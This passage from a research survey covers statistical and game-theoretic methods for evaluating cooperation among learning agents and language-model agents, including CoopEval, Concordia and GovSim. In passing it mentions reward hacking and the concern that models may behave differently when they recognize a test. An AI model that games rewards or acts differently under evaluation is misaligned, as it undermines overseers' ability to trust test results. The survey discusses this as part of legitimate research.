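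Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs. That range would show B's failures, but it would be the same if B's runs were spread evenly between 5 and 95 per cent. Most experiments on social dilemmas have few enough runs to plot every one, which shows both the spread and any clusters.

Researchers can also report the share of runs in which cooperation exceeds a threshold, such as 80 per cent, provided they choose the threshold before seeing the results. With few runs, this share is very uncertain. If an algorithm succeeds in 30 per cent of runs, a set of five runs will all fail 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), and a set of ten will all fail 3 per cent of the time. Five failures out of five are weak evidence that an algorithm never cooperates, because at the 95 per cent confidence level they are compatible with any success rate up to 45 per cent.

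### Bootstrap intervals over runs

A bootstrap interval estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times with replacement and recording how much the result varies. Its width can depend heavily on whether researchers redraw test episodes or trained pairs of agents. Suppose they train five pairs and test each in 1,000 episodes. Three pairs always cooperate and two never do, so the average cooperation rate is 60 per cent. Redrawing the 5,000 episodes gives an interval of about 59 to 61 per cent, while redrawing the five pairs gives 20 to 100 per cent.

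The narrow interval measures uncertainty about these five pairs, while the wide one measures uncertainty about the algorithm. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models trained on preferences, where prompting one trained model repeatedly can't replace independent training runs.

In multi-agent experiments, resampling should draw whole runs, because agents that trained together influenced each other. Five agents from one run are therefore not five independent results. Cross-play scores are not independent either. Ten runs of a two-player game give 90 cross-play pairings, but each run takes part in 18 of them, so one unusual run can shift the average considerably.

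Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable with few runs. If all five runs fail, every resample contains only failures, so the interval has zero width. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem and gives the 45 per cent limit above. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow.

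Repeating a run with the same seed tests whether the software is reproducible, but it adds no information about how much results vary between seeds. For *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for mixed-motive games, researchers trained agents on two cloud machines and ran one seed on both to check whether the outputs matched exactly.

### Reporting standards and where they fail

In a study of single-agent learning, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 video games, then sampled smaller sets of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The median score, the usual summary, had acceptable uncertainty only with 50 to 100 runs. Since few researchers can do that many, Agarwal and colleagues recommended bootstrap intervals, plots of the whole distribution of scores and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores.

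Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, audited 75 papers on agents that share one reward. A third of the papers reported no measure of uncertainty. They also reanalysed published results from 14 maps of a StarCraft benchmark, on which the algorithm QMIX had outperformed VDN. They could make the difference disappear by selecting six of the maps, with a mix of difficulties common in the literature. They propose a protocol with ten training runs, equal computing budgets for tuning every method, a fixed set of tasks and published raw data.

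Tanaka and Mahmood observe that reinforcement learning researchers often report only the uncertainty of average performance. In work on social dilemmas, the number of training runs varies widely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could train 1,024 pairs of pricing agents because lookup tables take little compute to train, whereas Willis and colleagues used five seeds per environment.

Much of the advice from 2021 and 2022 applies equally well when agents' interests conflict, but some of it doesn't. Gorsane and colleagues say that their statistical tools suit the shared-reward setting, where there is only one return to track, and they name the focus on that setting as a limitation. Three of the recommendations cause particular trouble:

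- They evaluate the best joint policy found during training. In a social dilemma, agents may alternate between cooperating and defecting as they learn, as they did in a run from *D3C*. Choosing the moment with the highest total would record such agents as cooperative. It also assumes that someone can choose for all the agents, while separate owners would each prefer the moment that was best for their own agent.
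- The interquartile mean ignores the lowest quarter of the scores. In a single environment, an algorithm that ends in mutual defection in a quarter of its runs can have the same interquartile mean as one that never does.
- They rescale returns so that the worst algorithm's result on a task is 0 and the best one's is 1. An algorithm's score then depends on which others the researchers included. When interests conflict, even its unscaled return may depend on them, because the other algorithms may be its partners.

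### What each method can observe

Agents can find it easier to cooperate when they know more about their partners. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, which introduced DUOS, lists the information each method receives during play in its tournaments. The table shows part of that list for the repeated matrix games. LOLA-OM is a version of LOLA that estimates its partner's policy from its partner's actions, and Reciprocator is Zhou and colleagues' method.

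| Method | Partner's actions | Partner's policy | Partner's payoffs | Partner's learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Observes | – | – | – |
| Shaper | Observes | – | – | – |
| M-FOS | – | Receives after each match | – | – |
| Naive learner | – | Receives after each match | – | – |
| LOLA-OM | Observes | Estimates | Receives | Assumes a naive learner |
| Reciprocator | Observes in practice matches | Receives after each match | Receives | – |

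Reciprocator also plays 2,048 practice matches of 20 rounds against its partner's current policy before each update. That is 40,960 rounds of practice per update, while a whole scored series between two methods lasts 1,000 rounds.

DUOS had the highest average score over the five games despite receiving less information than most of the other methods, so extra information during play can't explain its lead. If a method with privileged information had scored highest, it would have been unclear whether the algorithm or the information was responsible. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by giving every method the same information, or by ranking methods separately at each level of access to information.

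The table covers only the information used during play. While training DUOS, the researchers calculated the exact value of its policy against its partner's, which requires knowing both policies. This is reasonable if they control the training partners, but it gives DUOS an advantage over a method that learns only from games it has played.

When agents share one neural network, each agent learns from the experience of all the others, and they all follow the same conventions. If the network receives no input that identifies the agent, two agents with the same observations and memory can't take on different roles. Comparing an algorithm that uses a shared network with one that uses separate networks therefore tests the effect of sharing as well as the algorithm. To search for a profitable deviation, researchers have to give the deviating agent its own copy of the network, because otherwise training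 that agent would change its partners too.

### Training partners, tuning and stopping

The partners an agent trains with can matter more than the algorithm. M-FOS and Shaper entered the tournaments after training only against naive learners. DUOS trained with a mixture of partners, 40 per cent of them copies of itself at first and 30 per cent later. When it played a copy, the researchers gave both agents the pair's average payoff as a shared reward.

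Unsurprisingly, DUOS then did best with copies of itself. On a scale where the tournament's lowest self-play score in the prisoner's dilemma is 0 and its highest is 1, DUOS scored 1 and M-FOS 0.005. But when the researchers trained M-FOS outside the tournament with a curriculum that gradually introduces self-play, it scored 1.028. The original gap therefore reflects the training partners more than the two algorithms.

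The researchers also trained DUOS only in self-play and compared it with M-FOS, which used its curriculum. M-FOS had about 11 times as much self-play training in the prisoner's dilemma, while DUOS had about 270 times as much in the Coin Game, where the two methods earned almost the same. The paper describes this as a comparison of two methods, each with its own recipe and budget, and the results support no broader claim.

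Tuning alone can create or remove a difference between algorithms. M-FOS has a published score of 0.20 in matching pennies. It scored 0.134 with the learning rate printed in its paper and 0.194 with the rate in its authors' script, which was ten times as high. A researcher who trusted the printed rate would have entered a weakened version of M-FOS. To avoid this, the DUOS researchers first tried to reproduce each method's published results, and wrote down almost all the pass marks before running the checks. Reciprocator failed in all eight runs with its published formula but passed in all eight with its released code. LOQA and Advantage Alignment failed, so the researchers left them out of the tournaments. This is better than entering broken versions, but it means the tournaments don't show whether DUOS would outperform them.

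Even equal tuning may favour a method that works only at one scale of payoffs. For example, agents using MATE acknowledge each other with tokens of a fixed value x. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) find that MATE supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a token of 1 is large enough. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the token must be at least 10, although the players face the same dilemma. Testing each method at several scales without retuning would reveal this dependence.

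Rankings depend on how long the comparison runs. A version of DUOS without training against exploiters ranked third in the prisoner's dilemma after 10 matches and first after 50. In the Coin Game, each pairing lasted 16 episodes, but in Reciprocator's own paper its effect appeared only after about 25. Agarwal and colleagues found that the choice between final and maximum scores could also reverse a ranking. One algorithm had appeared better than another because its reported scores were the maximum reached during training, but when both were scored the same way, the evidence favoured the other. Plotting performance throughout training, with the stopping point fixed in advance, lets readers see how these choices affect the ranking.

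### Methods that change the rewards

Some methods promote cooperation by changing the rewards that agents learn from. An agent with inequity aversion, for example, loses part of its reward when it earns more than its partner. Social value orientation, which Guo and colleagues used, is another such method. In DRIVE, the method that Altmann and colleagues propose, agents exchange rewards:

1. An agent whose reward is at least as good as it expected announces the reward to its neighbours.
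2. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the announced reward.
3. The announcing agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

Suppose one agent defects and the other cooperates in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma. The defector announces 5. The cooperator, whose average is 0, announces nothing and replies with −5. After the exchange, the defector has 0 and the cooperator has 5.

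The table shows one player's payoffs with the original rewards and with both kinds of change. The inequity-averse agent loses half a point for every point it earns above its partner's payoff.

| Outcome for the player | Original | Inequity aversion | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

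Neither altered game is a prisoner's dilemma. With inequity aversion, a player does better by matching the other player's choice, whether that is to cooperate or defect, as in the Stag Hunt. With DRIVE, a player does better by cooperating whatever the other player does. Selfish learners may well cooperate in these games, but the games are easier problems than the original one.

Researchers should therefore calculate returns from the original rewards. Altmann and colleagues do this for welfare, which they define as the sum of the rewards from the environment. Researchers should calculate the gain from deviating in the same way. If two agents with inequity aversion cooperate unconditionally, neither can gain by deviating in the altered game, because defection would lower its payoff from 3 to 2.5, but in the original game each could gain 2 by defecting.

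These methods can be defended on the grounds that designers are free to choose their agents' rewards. A reward is a training tool, and a company that operates every robot in a warehouse has no reason to make them selfish. If agents with altered rewards collect more apples in total, the company benefits. This is a good defence of a claim about outcomes, as long as one designer controls all the agents.

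It does not establish stability when the agents have different owners, because an owner who cares about the original rewards could train an agent without inequity aversion and let it exploit the rest. Actual payments between agents do change what the owners receive, but then the deviations to test include refusing to pay. In DRIVE, a defector that never announces its reward keeps all 5 points, so the payoffs in the table hold only if something makes agents follow the protocol.

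### Tournaments depend on the entrants

A tournament pairs every method with every other and ranks them by average payoff. The DUOS paper added Shaper to its Chicken tournament after the first results were calculated, which shows how much one entrant can affect the results. The table lists four of the methods, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | Average without Shaper | Payoff against Shaper | Average with Shaper |
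|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.81 (1st) | 0.07 | 1.52 (3rd) |
| LOLA-OM | 1.78 (2nd) | 0.06 | 1.49 (4th) |
| Reciprocator | 1.70 (3rd) | 0.82 | 1.56 (1st) |
| Naive learner | 1.64 (4th) | 0.98 | 1.53 (2nd) |

Neither the four methods nor their payoffs against each other had changed. Shaper usually drives straight, so methods that give way to it earn nearly 1 and methods that don't give way usually crash. A tournament with more opponents like Shaper would favour methods that give way.

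Rescaling exaggerates these shifts. When Shaper joined, the naive learner's average fell from 1.64 to 1.53, but its score relative to the worst and best entrants rose from 0.20 to 0.87 because the other entrants' averages fell too. DUOS still ranked first over all five games, with a score of 0.815 and a 95 per cent interval of 0.78 to 0.85. The interval comes from redrawing training seeds, so it doesn't include uncertainty about which opponents a method will meet.

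A method can also fall in rank when its own payoff rises. DUOS had entered the Chicken tournament with a rule trained only on the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers replaced it with a rule trained on Chicken, in the version of the tournament without Shaper, DUOS's average payoff rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but its rank fell from first to third. The new rule yielded to M-FOS. This raised DUOS's payoff against M-FOS from 0.11 to 0.98, and M-FOS's tournament average from 1.60 to 2.31. In a social dilemma, unlike in a zero-sum game, ranking can penalize a method for benefiting its partners.

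Publishing the payoff of every pairing, as the DUOS paper does, lets readers recalculate each algorithm's average for the partners they expect. Researchers can also recompute the ranking with each entrant removed in turn and report how often the order changes.

### Would a user gain by switching algorithms?

A table of pairings can also serve as the payoff table of a game in which each user chooses a learning algorithm. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, calls this the learning game, and calls the game that the agents play the base game. A strategy in the learning game is a whole algorithm, which turns everything observed so far into a policy. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither user could increase its agent's long-run average reward by submitting a different algorithm. Ronen Brafman and Moshe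 Tennenholtz introduced the idea of learning equilibrium in 2003.

Agents can reach an equilibrium of the base game even when their algorithms are not in a learning equilibrium. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up in mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of the base game. But in Lu and colleagues' experiment, M-FOS earned far more against a naive learner than a second naive learner did, so a user could gain by switching to M-FOS. A deviation test on frozen policies would not detect this gain.

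The DUOS tournaments allow a rough test of whether either of two DUOS users would want to switch. The table compares what a user earns by keeping DUOS with the most it could earn by switching to another entrant while its partner keeps DUOS.

| Game | Keeps DUOS | Switches to the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.93 | 2.76 (LOLA-OM) |
| Chicken | 2.92 | 2.54 (LOLA-OM) |
| Stag Hunt | 3.79 | 3.57 (M-FOS) |
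| Coin Game, per step | 0.014 | 0.127 (Shaper) |

In the three matrix games, no other algorithm in the tournament does better against DUOS than DUOS itself. In the Coin Game, a user would gain by switching from DUOS to Shaper or M-FOS, so two DUOS agents are not in a learning equilibrium there. The matrix game result is weaker than the Coin Game result, since an algorithm outside the tournament might do better. A thorough search would train new algorithms to exploit DUOS and compare their rewards with those DUOS gets against itself. It would count the original rewards from the start of learning, because early mistakes also reduce the user's total reward.

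Clifton and Riché constructed algorithms that are in a learning equilibrium by design. Each one learns the policy that maximizes an agreed measure of welfare and checks whether its partner is doing the same. If the partner deviates, then for a limited period the algorithm learns and uses a policy that punishes the partner. Clifton and Riché proved that neither user can gain by switching algorithms, provided that each algorithm can verify how the other is learning and that both learn accurate enough policies. The gain here is a long-run average, so the proof does not rule out a switch that helps a user only for a limited time.

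An algorithm that can't inspect how its partner learns has to infer from the partner's actions whether the partner is cooperating. Clifton and Riché's algorithm does this with a statistical test. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the algorithm approached the best total payoff, while the algorithm and a naive learner ended up defecting against each other. A user would therefore not gain by switching to that naive learner, but might gain by switching to an algorithm designed to defect just rarely enough to pass the test.

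## How do the measures carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent plays a game by reading a description of the situation and writing its next move. Researchers usually don't train it on the game, so its network stays the same throughout, as in a frozen policy. But its policy also depends on the prompt, which explains the rules, payoffs and goal, and on any program around the model that stores memories or does calculations. A cooperation rate therefore describes the model together with its prompt and any such program.

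### What the prompt contributes

A language model has probably been trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and if it recognizes the game, it may repeat a textbook answer instead of working out what to do. To make this less likely, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) removes the game's name and replaces "cooperate" and "defect" with A and B. The prompts in *CoopEval*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, also avoid familiar names. However, the prompts must still include the payoffs, and a model may be able to recognize the game from those alone.

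The goal the models are given also matters. *CoopEval* instructs each model to maximize its own points, and in dilemmas played once, the newer models nearly always defect. This is evidence of how they behave under that instruction, and they might behave differently if a user asked for a fair result.

Even the story around the payoffs can change the result. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource that grows back. The resource is fish in a lake, grass in a pasture or clean water in a river, and the arithmetic is the same in all three. Models did better with the fish. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fish story is easier to reason about because it involves only one quantity, whereas the pasture has both sheep and grass. If so, the lower scores in the other two stories are due more to confusion than to selfishness.

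### The games and mechanisms in CoopEval

*CoopEval* compares ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish players in four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both charge 2.
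- In the public goods game, three players each have 1 point to keep or contribute. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally, so contributing a point returns only half a point to the contributor.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. An investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0, and the partner gets 20.

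The researchers added four mechanisms to these games. With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. With reputation, partners change every round, but players see their new partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, players can let a mediator choose their actions. For example, the mediator might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their actions. The models propose the mediators and contracts, then vote on them.

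The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Every combination of models played every game three times, except under reputation, where partners vary. Repeated games lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers weighted each round's payoff by the probability that the game would have continued that long. They warn that using an unweighted average, as some recent papers do, would evaluate a different game from the one described in the prompt.

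The table rescales the average payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
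| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best and reputation worst. The models made poor use of their partners' records. They even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but recovered only a third of the possible benefit in the three-player public goods game.

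Some of the results behind the averages are unequal. With contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Such results are possible because the contracts include side payments. Claude's average has a standard error of 0.62, so it may reflect a few very one-sided agreements.

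### Does CoopEval test stability?

*CoopEval* mainly measures outcomes. It also proves that each mechanism can support cooperation in equilibrium, although repetition and reputation both require future rounds to be sufficiently likely, and reputation also requires fuller records. The proof is about the games, not the models' policies. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

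The switching simulation comes closer to a stability test. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, lost its users. With repetition, mediation or contracts, users moved towards models that cooperate with each other. But users could choose only among the six models, and an agent designed to exploit those models might still have gained. The researchers leave purpose-built agents to future work.

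Researchers calculated best responses to some of the proposed rules and found that the models could usually write a contract that removed the incentive to defect. Under the proposed contracts, cooperation was at least as good as defection, whatever the others did, in 94 per cent of cases in the public goods game and 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma.

No similar calculation exists for the models' own policies in the repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under repetition barely changed as the researchers varied the continuation probability from 0.7 to 0.9. Theory predicts this, because with these payoffs grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any value from 0.5 upwards. A test at 0.3 would be more informative, because models that cooperate for strategic reasons should then stop. Under reputation, models cooperated more when the continuation probability was lower, the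 opposite of what the incentives suggest.

### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held with the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested whether agents could cooperate with strangers in situations they had to work out for themselves. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results. Twenty-five teams submitted agents built around the same small language model, Gemma 2 9B. Agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. In one scenario, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages, and in another, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

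As in Melting Pot, agents played in both resident and visitor modes. The final evaluation used scenarios and background agents that the teams had not seen, followed by a round in which the leading entries played each other.

The Concordia organizers scored each agent by its own return. They designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding arrangements that benefited everyone. If that design worked, a high return indicates cooperation. The Melting Pot contest had relied on a similar idea, but some teams ranked highly while their partners did badly. Some Concordia scenarios also included uncooperative background agents, and a high return in those scenarios may indicate self-protection rather than cooperation.

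The organizers ranked the agents using Elo ratings, a system from chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Three methods based on voting theory produced the same top three, so the choice of method probably mattered little for the leaders. Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible and 1 is the highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline agent designed to act rationally. Agents did worse in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or following conventions, and each requirement lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

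Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, so their agents may have overfit to the practice set. Every agent also ran on the same small model from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Survival, efficiency and equality in GovSim

In GovSim's fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses. Starting from a full lake, the group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, for all 12 months.

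Piatti and colleagues use the same equality measure as Perolat and colleagues, but define efficiency as the total catch divided by the sustainable maximum of 600 tons, capped at 100 per cent. They also add two measures, survival (the number of months before collapse) and survival rate (the share of runs that last all 12 months).

*Kant-Q* (2026) provides a reference point for these measures by training simple learners that don't use a language model to find the action that would be best if every agent did the same. The table compares these learners with some of the 2024 language models, whose results are averages over all three stories, and with a hypothetical group whose members each take 1 ton a month.

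| Agents | Survival rate | Months survived | Catch per agent | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20 | 17% | 0.91 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 58.5 | 49% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 | 55% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o with a greedy newcomer | 33% | 6.6 | 34.8 | 31% | 0.72 |
| *Kant-Q* | 100% | 12 | 120 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Each takes 1 ton (hypothetical) | 100% | 12 | 12 | 10% | 1.00 |

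The Llama agents emptied the resource in the first month but scored 0.91 for equality because they divided it fairly evenly. The hypothetical group has perfect survival and equality, yet it catches less than the Llama agents did, so evaluations need to report efficiency alongside survival.

Collapse doesn't prove that agents were selfish. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of a large catch. In support of this, groups survived significantly longer when the prompt told agents what would happen if everyone took as much as they planned to. This addition may have improved the agents' calculations, their moral reasoning, or both.

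The greedy newcomer, instructed to maximize its own profit, joined four established agents after three months. This tests how well the group copes with a newcomer, but it doesn't measure how much the newcomer gains by deviating. An agent prompted to exploit others may also do it poorly, as Mukobi and colleagues found in Welfare Diplomacy.

Agents can get a perfect GovSim score even when one of them could gain a lot by deviating. Suppose four agents always take 10 tons a month from a full lake. The fifth can do the same for 11 months and then take the remaining 60 tons in the last month, which raises its total from 120 tons to 170. *Kant-Q* avoids this problem in training by treating the game as having no final month, but the evaluation still lasts 12 months.

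Later researchers have changed GovSim in ways that make survival rates hard to compare:

- *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the conversations between agents, along with the hint about what would happen if everyone acted alike.
- *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds elections and makes the resource grow by a random factor between 1 and 3, so survival depends partly on luck.
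- *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything that remains.
- *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines five of the original measures into one score that gives most weight to survival and low overuse. A cautious group that catches very little could score well on it.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents fish from a lake and can write laws, fine each other and expel members. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five agents. Agents proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some that would have removed members, but then voted those laws down.

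### Training language models in social dilemmas

Training language models on the games brings back the problems of multi-agent learning. Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several open models in three two-player games, with each agent maximizing its own reward. All the models became greedy, even though language models tend to start out cooperative.

In one of the games, players divide items that each values at either 1 or 10. If they ask for more items than there are, each gets a share in proportion to its request. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, for a total value of 55. If the player who values them less asks for none, the total is 100. Over many rounds, both players do better by giving up the items they value less, but in any single round each gains by asking for everything.

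Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method. It reinforces actions that help an agent's partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages those actions when the agent has done worse. This teaches a form of reciprocity. The method needs both agents' rewards during training but not afterwards.

They also tested agents outside self-play. They paired greedy trained agents with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that had not been trained on these games, and found that the greedy agents could exploit it. They then froze an agent trained with Advantage Alignment and trained a selfish learner against it. The learner moved towards cooperation instead of learning to exploit the agent. Few studies of language models include this second experiment, the trained-deviator test. A stronger learner might still find a weakness in the agent.

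Arumugam and colleagues tested models against adversaries that can't adapt to the agent under test, and found that training a model to imitate expert play can make it easier to exploit. In a negotiation over several items, the adversaries' average advantage over Gemma 4 rose from 0.06 to 6.03 after imitation training, and fell to 0.14 after reinforcement learning with a penalty for being exploited. They claim that imitation made models easier to exploit in every game, but their own tables show that it reduced exploitation in poker for both models they tested. The text and the table also give different figures for Gemma in the prisoner's dilemma.

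Garcia Segura and colleagues evaluated each trained pair over 100 further games, which gives no information about other partners.

### Should researchers keep using the prisoner's dilemma?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that another round of prisoner's dilemma experiments is unlikely to help. Tilli considers cooperation in such experiments weak evidence about real situations because the games are too simple, small changes in wording affect the results, and the games appear in models' training data. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Finally, an agent that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate through incompetence, which would be falsely reassuring.

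Tilli proposes studying the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to, which she lists as motives, understanding of other agents, communication and commitment, response to norms, and strategic ability. Researchers would find out how each property affects interactions, and separately measure how strongly a given agent has it. They could test a property such as keeping promises in many tasks, so that the result depends less on one story or set of payoffs. Tilli acknowledges that a badly chosen list could undermine the approach, and she still sees a role for simulations in checking its predictions.

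Her point about incompetence has since lost some force, though the objections about wording and recognition still stand. In *CoopEval*, the newer models defected consistently in one-shot dilemmas, and when a mechanism made cooperation worthwhile, most of their stated reasons concerned their own payoffs. But GPT-5.2 often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods and traveler's games, where cooperating could have raised its payoff in later rounds.

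The best argument for keeping simple games is that researchers can calculate best responses in them. Tilli's list includes how easily others can exploit an agent, which is hard to measure without searching for a good exploiter. Suppose a model plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma and its prompt shows only the last three rounds. There are 64 possible records of three rounds and 21 shorter ones for the start of the game, so the model's policy under that prompt consists of 85 probabilities of cooperating. A researcher can estimate each one by presenting its record many times, then use dynamic programming to find the best response and the gain from deviating.

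Repeating the procedure with different wordings of the prompt would show how much the gain depends on the prompt, so researchers could measure the effect described in one of Tilli's objections. They can't use the procedure in GovSim or Concordia, because every sentence an agent writes can affect what happens next and there are too many possible conversations to list.
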